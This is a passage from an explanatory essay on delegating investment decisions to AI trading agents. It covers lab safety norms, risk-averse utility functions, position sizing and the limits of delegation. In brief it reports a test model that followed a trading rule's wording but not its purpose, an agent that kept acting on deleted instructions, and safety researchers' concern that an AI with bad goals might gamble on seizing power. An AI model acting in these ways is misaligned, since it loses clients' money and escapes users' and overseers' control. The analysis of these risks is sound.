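Some protection could come from the model itself. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to take special care before potentially destructive actions when working autonomously, because the moment before such an action is often the best time to ask a person. It also asks Claude to be unusually cautious when the stakes are high, since the model often sees only part of the situation. In the 2025 revision of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to limit side effects, favour reversible steps, and check with the user before costly ones.

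These norms guard well against a mistaken transfer but less well against an oversized trade, because buying a stock looks reversible when the agent can sell it a minute later. If the price falls, though, the exchange may close the position before the agent reacts, and the loss can't be undone. A client who turns off approvals has also told the agent not to ask. Neither company gives its models a general rule for how much of a client's money to stake.

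Written instructions can also fail when a model follows their wording but not their purpose, as Nof1 saw a test model do with a trading rule.

Some AI safety researchers have proposed training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources. Their main concern is that an AI with bad goals might gamble on seizing power. If it strongly preferred a modest sure gain to that gamble, people could offer it such a gain in exchange for cooperation.

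A simple version gives the AI a utility of 1 − e^(−x/1,000) for x dollars, so a certain $1,000 has a utility of 0.63. No prize can have a utility above 1, so a 10% chance of winning any amount, even a trillion dollars, has an expected utility of at most 0.1, and the AI takes the $1,000.

The same preference would work badly for managing clients' money. An investor with this utility holds a fixed dollar amount of a risky asset, however rich they are. For the earlier asset with an expected excess return of 4% and a standard deviation of 16%, the amount is

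0.04 / (0.001 × 0.16²) = about $1,560.

A sum of $1,600 is 16% of a $10,000 account but 0.16% of a $1 million account. The Merton share for an investor with risk aversion of 3 is 52% of either account. A trading agent therefore needs to separate any caution about its own resources from the client's tolerance for risk, as some models seemed to do in Mikaelson and colleagues' token game.

### Reasons for and against delegating

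The best argument for delegation is that many people manage risk badly, as the coin-toss and Crystal Ball games showed. An agent with a sensible rule can keep following it after a loss, when a person might double the stake or sell everything in a panic. It can also watch a position overnight.

This benefit depends on the client leaving the rule alone. A client who can rewrite the instructions right after a bad day can still act on most of the impulses that delegation should have kept in check. A one-day delay before any increase in risk would help, while reductions could take effect immediately.

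The argument against delegation is that an agent will carry out a bad instruction as steadily as a good one. One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of an invented stock, ROAR, every time its price falls 2% or more in a day. Suppose ROAR falls 3% a day for 30 trading days and the agent buys at each day's close. It will have spent $3,000 on shares now worth about $2,000, in a company that has lost 60% of its value. A person would probably have stopped to ask what was wrong with the company. The agent's instruction has no stopping condition, so each purchase concentrates the account further in ROAR.

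Public's clients face the same risk, since an agent keeps running until the client or the company stops it. Deleting an instruction may not stop an agent from following it, since one of Barton and colleagues' agents kept acting on deleted text. A client who changes their mind should therefore pause the agent, then check for orders it has already sent and what the account still holds.

Many brokers earn more when customers trade more, and Robinhood advertises its agents as tools for active traders. An agent that concludes it has no edge and stays in cash may be best for the client, but it brings the broker little business.

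Delegation makes most sense when the client can state the right position in advance, such as 60% of the account in a broad share fund and 40% in bonds. The agent then has little freedom over the size of its bets, and the client can easily check the result. Delegation makes least sense when the client hopes the agent will find a way to beat the market and decide how much to stake on it. A client who still wants to try this can limit the damage better by using a small account that doesn't allow borrowing than by relying on a promise from the model to be careful.
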